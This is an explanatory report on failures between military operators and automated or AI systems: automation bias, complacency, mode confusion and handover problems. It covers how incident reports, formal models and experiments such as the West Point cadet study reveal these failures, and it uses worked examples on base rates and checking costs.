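# Failures between operators and AI systems in the military, and how incident reports reveal them

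## Human-machine teams in armed forces and the ways they fail

A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated or AI system that share a task and depend on each other's output. Armed forces have used such teams for decades. Computers on warships sort radar contacts into friendly and hostile, autopilots hold drones on course while their crews watch a camera feed, and newer software picks out vehicles in satellite images for an analyst to check. Some failures in these teams come from a broken part or a careless person, but others happen even though the machine works as its engineers intended and the operator acts as most trained operators would.

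The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team", arguing that it implies a partner that designers cannot deliver, and prefers terms such as "supertools". *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by a committee of the US National Academies, reports his objection but keeps the word because the team members depend on each other to get the task done. The committee rejects the idea that this gives person and machine equal authority or responsibility.

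### Three teams, and the person's place in them

Air-defence operators sit at consoles that display what the radar has found. A computer gives each aircraft a symbol on the screen based on its speed, height, course and reply to IFF (identification friend or foe, a coded radio exchange that lets an aircraft show it is friendly). The crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to trust the symbol.

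The crew of a large drone, usually a pilot and a sensor operator, works from a ground station that can be thousands of kilometres from the aircraft. The autopilot does most of the flying, so the pilot's job is largely supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated system and stepping in when needed.

A targeting cell is a group of analysts and officers who find, check and propose targets. Its AI tools are decision-support systems, which provide information or a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. Such tools can greatly reduce the number of people a cell needs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a US Army corps whose twenty-person cell, using such a tool, performed about as well as a cell of more than two thousand people from the 2003 Iraq war. If the volume of targets stays the same, each of the twenty has a hundred times as much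 to check.

Writers on military AI describe a person as "in the loop" if the machine waits for their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if it acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. Some air-defence systems can run either way, with one setting in which the operator must press a key to fire and another in which the system fires unless the operator forbids it. US policy requires neither arrangement but calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

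Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a person in the loop provides less protection than the phrase suggests. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe climb and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible and watches closely, but stays out of the loop on purpose. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* gives a NATO working group's criteria for meaningful control: a person needs freedom to choose, a way to affect the system, time to use it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An officer who has to approve a target every twenty seconds is in the loop, but probably doesn't have enough time for meaningful control.

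### Rules, machine learning and language models

Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. For example, if a contact flies above a certain speed, on a certain course, and sends no IFF reply, the system displays it as hostile. The same input under the same settings gives the same output, and an investigator can usually trace a bad output to a particular rule.

In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, such as images with the tanks marked, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits the examples. Because nobody writes a rule for recognizing a tank, investigators have no such rule to look up after an accident. These systems do well on material that resembles their training examples but can fail on other material, a weakness that Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) call brittleness in *Trusted Partners*.

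A language model is a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text such as summaries, plans, computer code and answers to questions. It can word its answer to the same question differently each time, and its mistakes tend to be fluent. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors are now often plausible but false output, whereas an older machine might have failed visibly.

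Armed forces use rule-based automation, machine learning and decision-support systems in 2026, though the public record is fullest for the United States. Rule-based automation runs autopilots and much of the engagement logic in air-defence systems such as the US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Machine learning recognises images and helps predict when equipment will need repair. It is also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support platform that merges sensor and intelligence data and speeds up targeting. In 2021, Konaev and colleagues judged machine learning largely unready for operations beyond some information processing. Maven now has more than 100,000 users, about twice as many as in January, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Other countries have their own decision-support systems, including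 Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Lavender.

Armed forces use language models mostly for office work, as far as public sources show. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT joined it in August for unclassified documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Language models also run in classified systems, including Maven. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models in those systems with models from other suppliers (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If an incident report from this year named only "Maven", readers could not tell which model was running, or whether the faulty output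 came from a language model, an image classifier or an ordinary database.

### The main failures

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, distinguish misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). The distinction dates back to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people who work with AI, pairs it with the usual standard for good reliance, which is that trust should match how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. The examples that follow are invented.

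Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, which is acting on wrong advice. For example, a targeting officer might approve a strike on what the software has marked as a missile launcher, although a second image on the same screen shows a water tanker. It can also lead to an error of omission, which is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. A sensor operator might watch a column of trucks cross the screen and not report it because the detection software drew no box around it.

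One such error does not establish the bias. Suppose the software labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, and an analyst working alone labels 80 correctly. An analyst who accepts every label will make five errors, compared with 20 when working alone. Those five errors count as over-reliance only if the analyst could have checked evidence that pointed to the mistake, such as the second image.

Reduced monitoring, or complacency, means checking the machine less than the task requires. For example, a drone pilot might answer messages for ten minutes while the autopilot holds altitude, and miss a slow fall in oil pressure. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, so the word's suggestion of laziness is unfair. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and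 simple practice does not remove it.

Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. For example, an analyst who sees the software mistake a tractor for a tank might ignore its labels for the rest of the month and miss a real tank that it had marked. Kahn and colleagues point out that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but that an operator without this bias is not necessarily averse and may just be using the tool as intended.

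A system's mode determines how it responds to a given input, and mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the system is in a different mode from the one it is actually in. For example, a missile operator who believes the console is in training mode might press "engage" to rehearse a drill and launch a real missile because the console is in live mode. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, traces such problems to misidentifying the current mode, misunderstanding how the system behaves in it, or failing to predict what the system will do next.

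Situation awareness is an operator's correct grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command and control, divides it into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting them into the near future. An operator can fail at projection while still perceiving and understanding the situation. For example, a watch officer might read every symbol on the plot correctly but not realise that an outgoing missile will cross the path of a friendly helicopter, because software now does the plotting that used to make such dangers obvious.

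Manual skills decay more slowly. A drone pilot who has used automatic landing for a year might break the undercarriage when the system fails and the pilot has to land by hand. The best recent figure comes from medicine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within three months of its introduction. Soldiers may lose their skills at a very different rate.

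Poor handover from machine to person is the sudden version of the same problem. For example, an autopilot might disconnect in icy cloud with a single tone, leaving the pilot four seconds to work out what it had been correcting for. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents with civilian AI systems, separates failed handovers and interventions from cases with no timely intervention, because the user's options differ between the two.

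One of these failures can lead to another. A pilot who stops monitoring loses situation awareness, which makes the handover worse. The table lists the trace each failure might leave and the explanation an investigator might wrongly accept.

| Failure | Trace in an incident report | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | Log of a wrong recommendation and an approval seconds later, with no other source opened | A pure software fault, or a reasonable decision on bad information |
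| Error of omission | Log without an alert, beside a recording in which the target is visible; testimony about waiting for the alarm | Sensor fault, or plain inattention |
| Reduced monitoring | Long gap in the operator's inputs; testimony about other tasks | Laziness, fatigue, or a quiet shift |
| Algorithm aversion | Log of correct advice followed by an override or a muted alert; testimony about earlier false alarms | Indiscipline, or sound judgement with bad luck |
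| Mode confusion | Display or switch setting that conflicts with the operator's account of it | A slip of the finger, or a launch "by itself" |
| Loss of situation awareness | Radio calls and testimony that do not fit the recorded tracks | Late or missing sensor data |
| Decay of manual skill | Training record with few recent manual hours; rough control inputs | Lack of aptitude, or a fault in the controls |
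| Poor handover | Times of the disconnection and of the first human input; sound or wording of the alert | Slow reactions, or only the fault that set off the handover |

Logs alone seldom show how carefully an officer checked an AI system's label before approving it. An approval after two seconds looks the same whether the officer trusted the label blindly or had already studied the vehicle for an hour on another screen. Testimony can distinguish the two cases, but a witness who faces punishment has reason to claim the earlier study. Many records contain neither logs nor testimony. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely document details such as approval requirements consistently enough for fine-grained coding, even though they studied civilian cases with public sources.

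### Telling a teaming failure from a fault or an error

An event was at least partly a teaming failure if a different display, division of work or training would have prevented it with the same machine and the same person. The missile operator's error in the drill easily meets this test, because a red border around the screen in live mode might have been enough to prevent it. A burned-out radar transmitter is a machine fault, because no screen layout can restore the missing signal. An operator who sees the live-mode warning, understands it and fires anyway in anger has committed a purely human error, or a crime.

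The test fits how specialists describe mode errors. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, explains that such an error requires both a user who has lost track of the configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. The test also fits the civilian AI incidents, where Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between points of human involvement. And it counters the habit, which *Perspectives on Human Error* describes across many industries, of blaming failure on erratic individuals in a system that otherwise worked as designed.

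The test is vulnerable to hindsight. Once the outcome is known, an investigator can nearly always imagine a display that would have helped, which would make nearly every accident a teaming failure. The test is only useful if the proposed change was feasible before the event and would have helped other competent operators in the same position. It can also give more than one answer for the same accident. In the water-tanker case, the wrong label was a machine fault and accepting it was a teaming failure, and a report can record both.

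Training is the least certain of the three remedies. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Kahn and colleagues found West Point cadets less prone to it than comparable civilians and think military education may be part of the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) treat the user, the technical design and the organisation as separate sources of the bias. On that view, training operators will do little to reduce bias caused by a misleading display.

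### What each kind of evidence can observe

Researchers use formal models to work out, without observing operators, what an operator should do under stated assumptions about accuracy and the consequences of errors, or which sequences of inputs could leave an operator wrong about the mode. In controlled experiments, they can observe reliance as a tendency, because they know the right answer on every trial and can vary the machine's accuracy while holding the rest constant. However, the participants are often students, and their mistakes don't put lives at risk.

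Accident investigators work with logs, switch positions and testimony, and can sometimes reconstruct a handover second by second. They do this mostly after a serious mishap ("mishap" is the US military's word for an unplanned event that causes injury or damage, graded by severity) and much less often after a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Unlike investigations of single accidents, journalists' and officials' accounts of recent wars describe routine practice, such as how long reviewers spent on a target or what error rate commanders accepted. Readers can seldom use these accounts to check whether a particular recommendation was right.

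Studies that pool many incident reports can find patterns that no single case would reveal, provided the reports describe how the operator and machine interacted. Most of the older reports concern rule-based systems, so patterns found in them may not hold for machine learning. To calculate a failure rate, researchers also need data that a list of incidents does not contain, namely the number of hours, engagements or recommendations in which a failure could have happened.

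## Theoretical models of misplaced reliance and mode confusion

An operator's trust in a warning should depend partly on the base rate, which is how common something is before considering a test result or machine label. Warnings from a detector with fixed accuracy can be right almost every time in one war and wrong most of the time in the next, because the mix of objects it observes has changed.

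### Rare targets and false labels

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the rule-based Patriot system operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, and gave the ratio as 4,000 friendly to one enemy.

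Suppose an air-defence computer correctly labels 99% of enemy missiles as hostile but also labels 0.1% of friendly aircraft as hostile. These two rates are invented, and Patriot's real rates may be quite different. There are 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, so for each missile the computer produces an average of 0.99 correct hostile labels and 4 false ones. About 20% of its hostile labels are therefore correct (0.99 / 4.99), even though it classifies 99.9% of all objects correctly.

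Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than improving detection. Even if the computer caught every missile, the share of hostile labels that were right would still be 20%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,000 before half the labels were right, and to about 1 in 36,000 before nine in ten were.

If the same computer faces a heavy attack, with one missile for every friendly aircraft, its hostile labels are right 99.9% of the time. A crew that trained for such an attack would learn, correctly, to trust the label, and would then keep trusting it in conditions where four hostile labels in five are false. The Defense Science Board found a mismatch of this kind with Patriot. The system's operating routine was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq.

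A second source of evidence can make a weak label more reliable if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the crew can ask a headquarters that recognises 95% of friendly aircraft and never mistakes a missile for one. The number of false labels falls from four to an average of 0.2, and the share of remaining labels that are correct rises to 83%. The gain disappears if headquarters only repeats what the battery's own computer sent it. An IFF reply is also a poor second source, because the computer has already used it to choose the label. In Iraq the crews often had little else to consult. The Defense Science Board judged that the IFF system had performed very poorly, and that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a weak link even to its own battalion.

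The 4,000-to-1 ratio compares flights with engagements across the whole war, so it does not describe what any one crew had on its screen. About 60 Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft, so the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance would occur about twice in two million observations, and Patriot crews shot down two coalition aircraft in that war.

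Firing can be justified even when the label identifying a target as a missile is right only one time in five. If the crew has no time to learn more, firing does less harm on average whenever a missile that gets through would do more than four times the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. A crew that has time should gather more information before deciding.

### When a check is worth its cost

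Whether to look further is a question of costs. Let p be the chance that the machine's advice is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the mistake, L the loss that catching it avoids, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays if

p × d × L > c

As software becomes more reliable, checking its output becomes less worthwhile. Suppose an analyst uses software to sort supply requests. A check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error that slips through takes the office 500 minutes to fix. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 minutes of rework, so it is worth making. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves only 4 minutes, so the analyst does better to skip it.

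When a mistake could kill someone, saving a few minutes of an officer's time hardly justifies skipping a check, even if the machine is wrong only once in a thousand cases. Checking can do serious harm when the delay itself is dangerous, as when a missile is 40 seconds away, or when checking one target takes time from a more doubtful one. A low error probability p is therefore a much better excuse for not checking in an air-defence battery under attack than in a targeting cell with hours to decide.

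The value of p also has to fit the specific advice. In the air-defence example, the computer mislabels about one object in a thousand overall, but a hostile label is wrong 80% of the time and a friendly label about once in 400,000. An operator who relied on the overall figure would check hostile labels far too little.

A better machine may not improve safety if operators check its recommendations less often. The table assumes 1,000 recommendations and that operators catch 80% of the errors in those they check.

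| Machine's error rate | Share of recommendations checked | Errors the machine makes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 14 |
| 2% | 30% | 20 | about 15 |
| 2% | 90% | 20 | about 6 |

After the upgrade lowers the error rate from 5% to 2%, a cell that cuts its checks from 900 to 300 ends up with about as many errors as before. The upgrade has saved the analysts time but has not reduced errors. Whether that was a mistake depends on what they did with the time they would have spent on the other 600 checks.

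The incident files would look quite different, though. With the older machine, analysts had checked and missed 9 of the 14 remaining errors, while with the newer one, nobody had checked 14 of the roughly 15. An investigator who read only those files could easily conclude that the analysts had become careless, although the cell's error count had hardly changed.

Analysts seldom know the error rate p, and they learn it mainly by checking. Even if 100 perfect checks find no mistake, the error rate could still be about 3%. An analyst who then checks less will also take longer to notice if the rate rises. This is a particular danger with brittle machine-learning systems, which can start making more mistakes when an enemy repaints its vehicles or the first snow falls.

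*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. In that model, the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, monitoring had a higher cost among participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. The model conflicts with p × d × L > c because the two define costs differently, so a researcher has to state the costs before calling an operator's checking rational or complacent.

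### Bainbridge's ironies

The formula treats d as a fixed number, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to think that automation itself lowers it. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, where rule-based controllers had taken over much of the routine work. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, typically watching the controller and taking over when it fails.

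Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

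Judging the controller's decisions is harder still. The plant's owners installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owners automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail in a disagreement. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An officer faces much the same task when given one minute to review a recommendation that software has drawn from thousands of intercepted messages.

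To take over from an automatic controller, operators need to know what the process is doing as well as how to control it. Operators who ran a plant manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to the controls by an alarm has no such time to prepare, and has to act on very little information when something unusual is wrong. The automatic controller may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

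Bainbridge's remedies require substantial resources and include regular periods of manual control, practice on simulators, and computers that decide slowly enough, and by methods familiar enough, for a person to follow. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at intervening. Bainbridge also mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

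*Ironies of Automation* draws on industrial examples and other people's experiments, and some of its claims apply to armed forces better than others. Its half-hour limit on sustained attention concerns displays on which almost nothing happens. That fits a radar crew on a quiet night, but not an officer who receives a target every twenty seconds and has too much to look at.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) applied these arguments to air defence in *The Human Side of Automation*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory. They warn that the tasks automation leaves to the operator can be unreasonable in two ways. The workload may not suit a human being, and they consider too little work potentially more troublesome than too much. The tasks may also not fit together, so that the operator cannot form a mental model, a working idea of how the system turns inputs into results. An operator without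 one will struggle to step in when the automation fails.

They also reproduce a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator altogether. In the middle, a single step separates an operator in the loop from an operator on the loop. If the operator isn't paying attention, the computer can't fire in the first case but can in the second.

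In a 2017 report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Hawley still considered people "very poor" at the monitoring and intervention that supervisory control requires.

### Attention, or a sensible economy?

If reduced checking is a sensible response to a good machine, operators should check more as soon as the stakes rise or the machine gets worse. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give reasons to doubt that they will. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately, by how operators distribute their attention.

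In their model, a reliable machine, a heavy workload and the operator's own disposition all incline the operator to attend less to the raw data behind the machine's output. This inclination grows with each uneventful hour and weakens when the operator notices a failure.

Parasuraman and Manzey agree with the rational account that looking less often counts as complacency only relative to a standard for how often the operator should look. They disagree with it about how operators come to look less. A run without errors is weak evidence about p, because a machine that errs once in a hundred cases still has a 13% chance of getting through 200 cases without a mistake. In the attention model, the operator looks less often after such a run anyway.

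They also disagree about what happens during a check. An operator may open the second image and look straight at the water tanker but fail to register it because the software has already called it a missile launcher. In the formula, d falls as trust rises. In the earlier example, where the machine has a 2% error rate and analysts must check 90% of its output, the commander expects about 6 errors to remain. If trust has cut the catch rate from 80% to 30%, about 15 remain, as many as if the analysts had checked only 30% of the output at the original catch rate. The log would show 900 completed checks at either catch rate.

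The evidence favours a mixture of the two accounts. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions do not prevent automation bias is hard to reconcile with operators who simply weigh the effort of checking against the harm from errors, since such operators would respond to being told that errors are serious. But an operator watching five screens may be right to neglect the most reliable one, so low attention alone does not prove a mistake. Experimenters can separate the accounts by recording what operators looked at and then changing the machine's error rate, but investigators of a real accident can rarely do either.

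### Losing track of the mode

In mode confusion, the operator is wrong about what the machine is doing, whereas in the failures discussed so far the operator knew what it was doing but misjudged how far to trust it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how pilots work with cockpit automation, use the term mode awareness for the ability to track and anticipate an automated system's behaviour.

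An experiment in the early 1990s used a Boeing 737 simulator to test how well 20 airline pilots understood the aircraft's rule-based automation. Before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at about 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 described a procedure that left it connected. One of the other four thought disconnecting it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

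Older automation changed mode only when someone pressed a button. Newer systems also change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a preset altitude or to keep the aircraft out of danger, so a pilot can lose track of the mode without touching anything. A button's effect can also depend on hidden conditions. In one airliner, selecting a lower altitude put the aircraft into a different descent mode if it was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, which contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990. Displays can also make modes hard to tell apart. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same on the screen as a descent angle of 2.5 degrees.

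### Degani and Heymann's search for disagreements

In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a four-step method for finding such traps in a machine's design before anybody operates it. The method uses state machines, each of which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another.

1. The analyst writes down the machine as a state machine, including the changes that it makes by itself.
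2. The analyst writes a second state machine for the operator's picture of the machine, based on the manual, the training and what the display shows.
3. The analyst decides which differences matter for the task. If a drone can hold its position by satellite or by inertial sensors and the operator has no need to know which, the two states count as one.
4. A computer starts both state machines together, feeds them every possible sequence of events, and records each pair of states that they can reach. A pair that disagrees on something that matters is a potential mode confusion.

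The search can also find actions that the machine accepts but the operator does not know about, and actions that the operator expects to work but the machine ignores.

A simplified drone with three modes illustrates mode confusion. In manual mode the drone follows the stick, and keeps its last heading if nobody steers. In loiter mode it circles, and in return mode it flies back to base. The "hold" button switches the drone from manual or return to loiter, and from loiter to manual. The "home" button always selects return. If the radio link drops for a few seconds, the drone switches to return and stays there after the link recovers, but the screen does not change. The operator knows exactly what both buttons do but does not know that losing the link changes the mode.

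| Event | Drone's actual mode | Mode the operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Manual | Manual |
| Operator presses "hold" | Loiter | Loiter |
| Link drops and recovers | Return | Loiter |
| Operator presses "hold" to take manual control | Loiter | Manual |
| Operator presses "hold" to make the drone circle | Manual | Loiter |

Every button the operator presses is correct for the mode they think the drone is in. By the last line, they believe it is circling safely and let go of the stick, but it is flying straight with nobody steering it.

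Three modes on each side give nine possible pairs. The search shows that seven can occur and that the drone and the operator disagree in four of them. It can also compare remedies. Giving each mode its own button leaves two disagreements, both of which arise when the link drops and end at the next button press. Announcing mode changes on the screen removes all four, as long as the operator notices the announcement.

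That proviso is the weak point, because the disagreements return if the analyst allows for an operator who sometimes misses the message. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, some pilots took several minutes to realise that a guidance signal had failed, although its indications had vanished from the display they were looking at. The toy model can also predict a disagreement that would not occur in practice, since a real operator might see from the camera picture that the drone had stopped circling.

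Such a search is a kind of formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a model has or lacks some property. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews its use on systems that people operate and describes the proofs as applying to an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. The scaling is necessary because the number of states grows rapidly as parts are added. A console with 20 two-way switches has more than a million settings, and pairing it with an equally detailed model of the operator gives about a trillion combinations. Analysts therefore simplify the model, and the proof does not cover what they leave out.

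The method suits rule-based automation, whose engineers can list the modes and the events that change them. Engineers cannot write such a list for an image classifier. An analyst can still model the software around the classifier, for example by assuming that it might return any label at any moment, but the search then cannot show which images the classifier will get wrong.

### Failure types on an activity diagram

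In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) of Synoptix, a British engineering firm, propose a looser method that does cover AI components. They want developers to look for failures between person and machine while the system is still being designed.

The analyst first draws an activity diagram, a flow chart with one lane for the person and one for the machine. Each lane follows a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Every arrow between the lanes marks an interaction, such as a recommendation on an operator's screen. For each arrow, the analyst goes through a general list of failure types, rewords the relevant ones to fit the system, and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

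The list covers the machine's output and how a person treats it, which may be to use it as the designer intended, or to misuse, abuse or neglect it. The examples in the table come from an invented tool that labels vehicles in aerial images.

| Property | Question for the analyst | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | Five labels in 100 are wrong |
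| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Most of the wrong labels are on farm vehicles |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | One image comes back as "tank", then as "truck" |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the output greatly? | The label flips when a shadow moves |
| Uncertainty | Does the system handle and report its confidence properly? | A bare guess and a near-certain match look alike on the screen |
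| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually near the limits of the design? | The labels become useless at the first snowfall |

Larwood and colleagues apply the method to an imaginary air-traffic-control aid that recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into the landing sequence. At the arrow where the recommendation reaches the controller, they find that the sequence may keep changing, and that the controller may be unable to understand the recommendation or may take too long to understand it. Tracing forward from an incomprehensible recommendation, they find that the controller may either stop reading the advice or accept it without understanding it. They trace the same problem back to unusual input data and to software that overreacts to small changes.

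An investigator could use the forward trace in reverse. If one controller ignores an aid and another approves everything it proposes, both may be reacting to the same unreadable display rather than showing a difference in character. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance once a system is in use. They also suggest a warning when the system nears its design limits, though they concede that those limits may be hard to detect.

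They say their lists are incomplete and give no fixed procedure for the tracing, so two analysts could reach different results from the same diagram. Because their worked example is imaginary, it cannot show whether the method finds the failures operators later encounter.

An analyst who examines only the arrows can also overlook a missing one. When the toy drone loses its link and changes mode, the operator receives nothing, so the diagram has no crossing arrow at that point for the analyst to check. Degani and Heymann's search would find the problem because it compares the two sides after every event, whether or not a message passed between them.

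Neither method shows how likely a failure is. The search shows that four events can leave the toy drone flying with nobody in control, but how often this happens depends on how often the link drops and what operators do next. Both methods also leave out pressure from outside the pair. For example, a commander's quota of approvals per shift appears in neither lane of the diagram, although it may determine how long an officer looks at each recommendation.

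## Controlled experiments on how operators use machine advice

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, were less prone to automation bias than civilians. They tested 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Like nearly all the cadets, the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

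### Cadets, civilians and an unidentified aircraft

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wing, the shape of its wingtip and the shape of its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times without a time limit and learned at once whether they were right. In the ten rounds that counted, they had either ten or seven seconds and could see less of the aircraft. A feature could be completely hidden in the five hard rounds, leaving no way to verify the answer. In the five easy rounds, a careful participant could still work it out.

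After each first answer, a supposed teammate gave a verdict, "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the verdict was right. They had prepared all the advice themselves, and it was wrong about half the time whether it was labeled as AI or human. In about one round in nine, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

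In the easy rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion by how often participants did not take correct AI advice. The rate was 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. At face value, the cadets were less than half as prone to automation bias as the civilians and about as averse to correct advice.

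The denominators change that picture. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, about 44% of them (519) with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues divide by 516, so their denominator seems to include every easy round with AI advice, even the half in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone.

| Easy rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
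| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if those were half | about 8% | about 18% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

A regression in the same paper, using only the trials with wrong advice, gives almost the same figures as the fourth row. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimated chance of following a wrong recommendation is 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). These numbers are more useful to a commander, who wants to know how many of the machine's mistakes the operator will miss. They are probably too low for operators who start with the right answer, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer when the wrong advice arrived and so had nothing to switch.

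The aversion figure has a worse problem, because it probably includes many trials in which cadets had identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer. If half of the 516 trials carried right advice, cadets "rejected" it in 229 of about 258, or nearly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only trials in which the AI's advice differed from the participant's answer, but the totals look too large for that. They do warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The near-identical 44% and 45% are therefore weak evidence that cadets and civilians distrust good advice equally, and for the paper's further finding that aversion is much more common than bias.

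The difference in automation bias looks more solid, though its cause is unclear. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. Yet in the regression neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained. Something else about the cadets may explain the gap, such as their military training, their nationality or their motives for taking part. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for which they received a bonus worth 0.1% of the marks in a course.

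The three years between the surveys are another possible cause. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. But such knowledge might affect whether someone believes an AI. Most of the civilians surveyed in 2022 had probably never noticed a chatbot confidently stating something false, while most cadets probably had by 2025.

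The design also leaves out errors of omission, because a participant who received no advice had no second chance to answer. The participants were cadets, not yet officers, let alone officers with ten years' experience of one system.

### A little knowledge of AI

The civilian data came from a larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, experience with software and exposure to the subject.

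As expected, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the least background to 25% for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The rise was steepest for familiarity with AI as a topic, where the chance went from 19% to 29% before falling to 22%.

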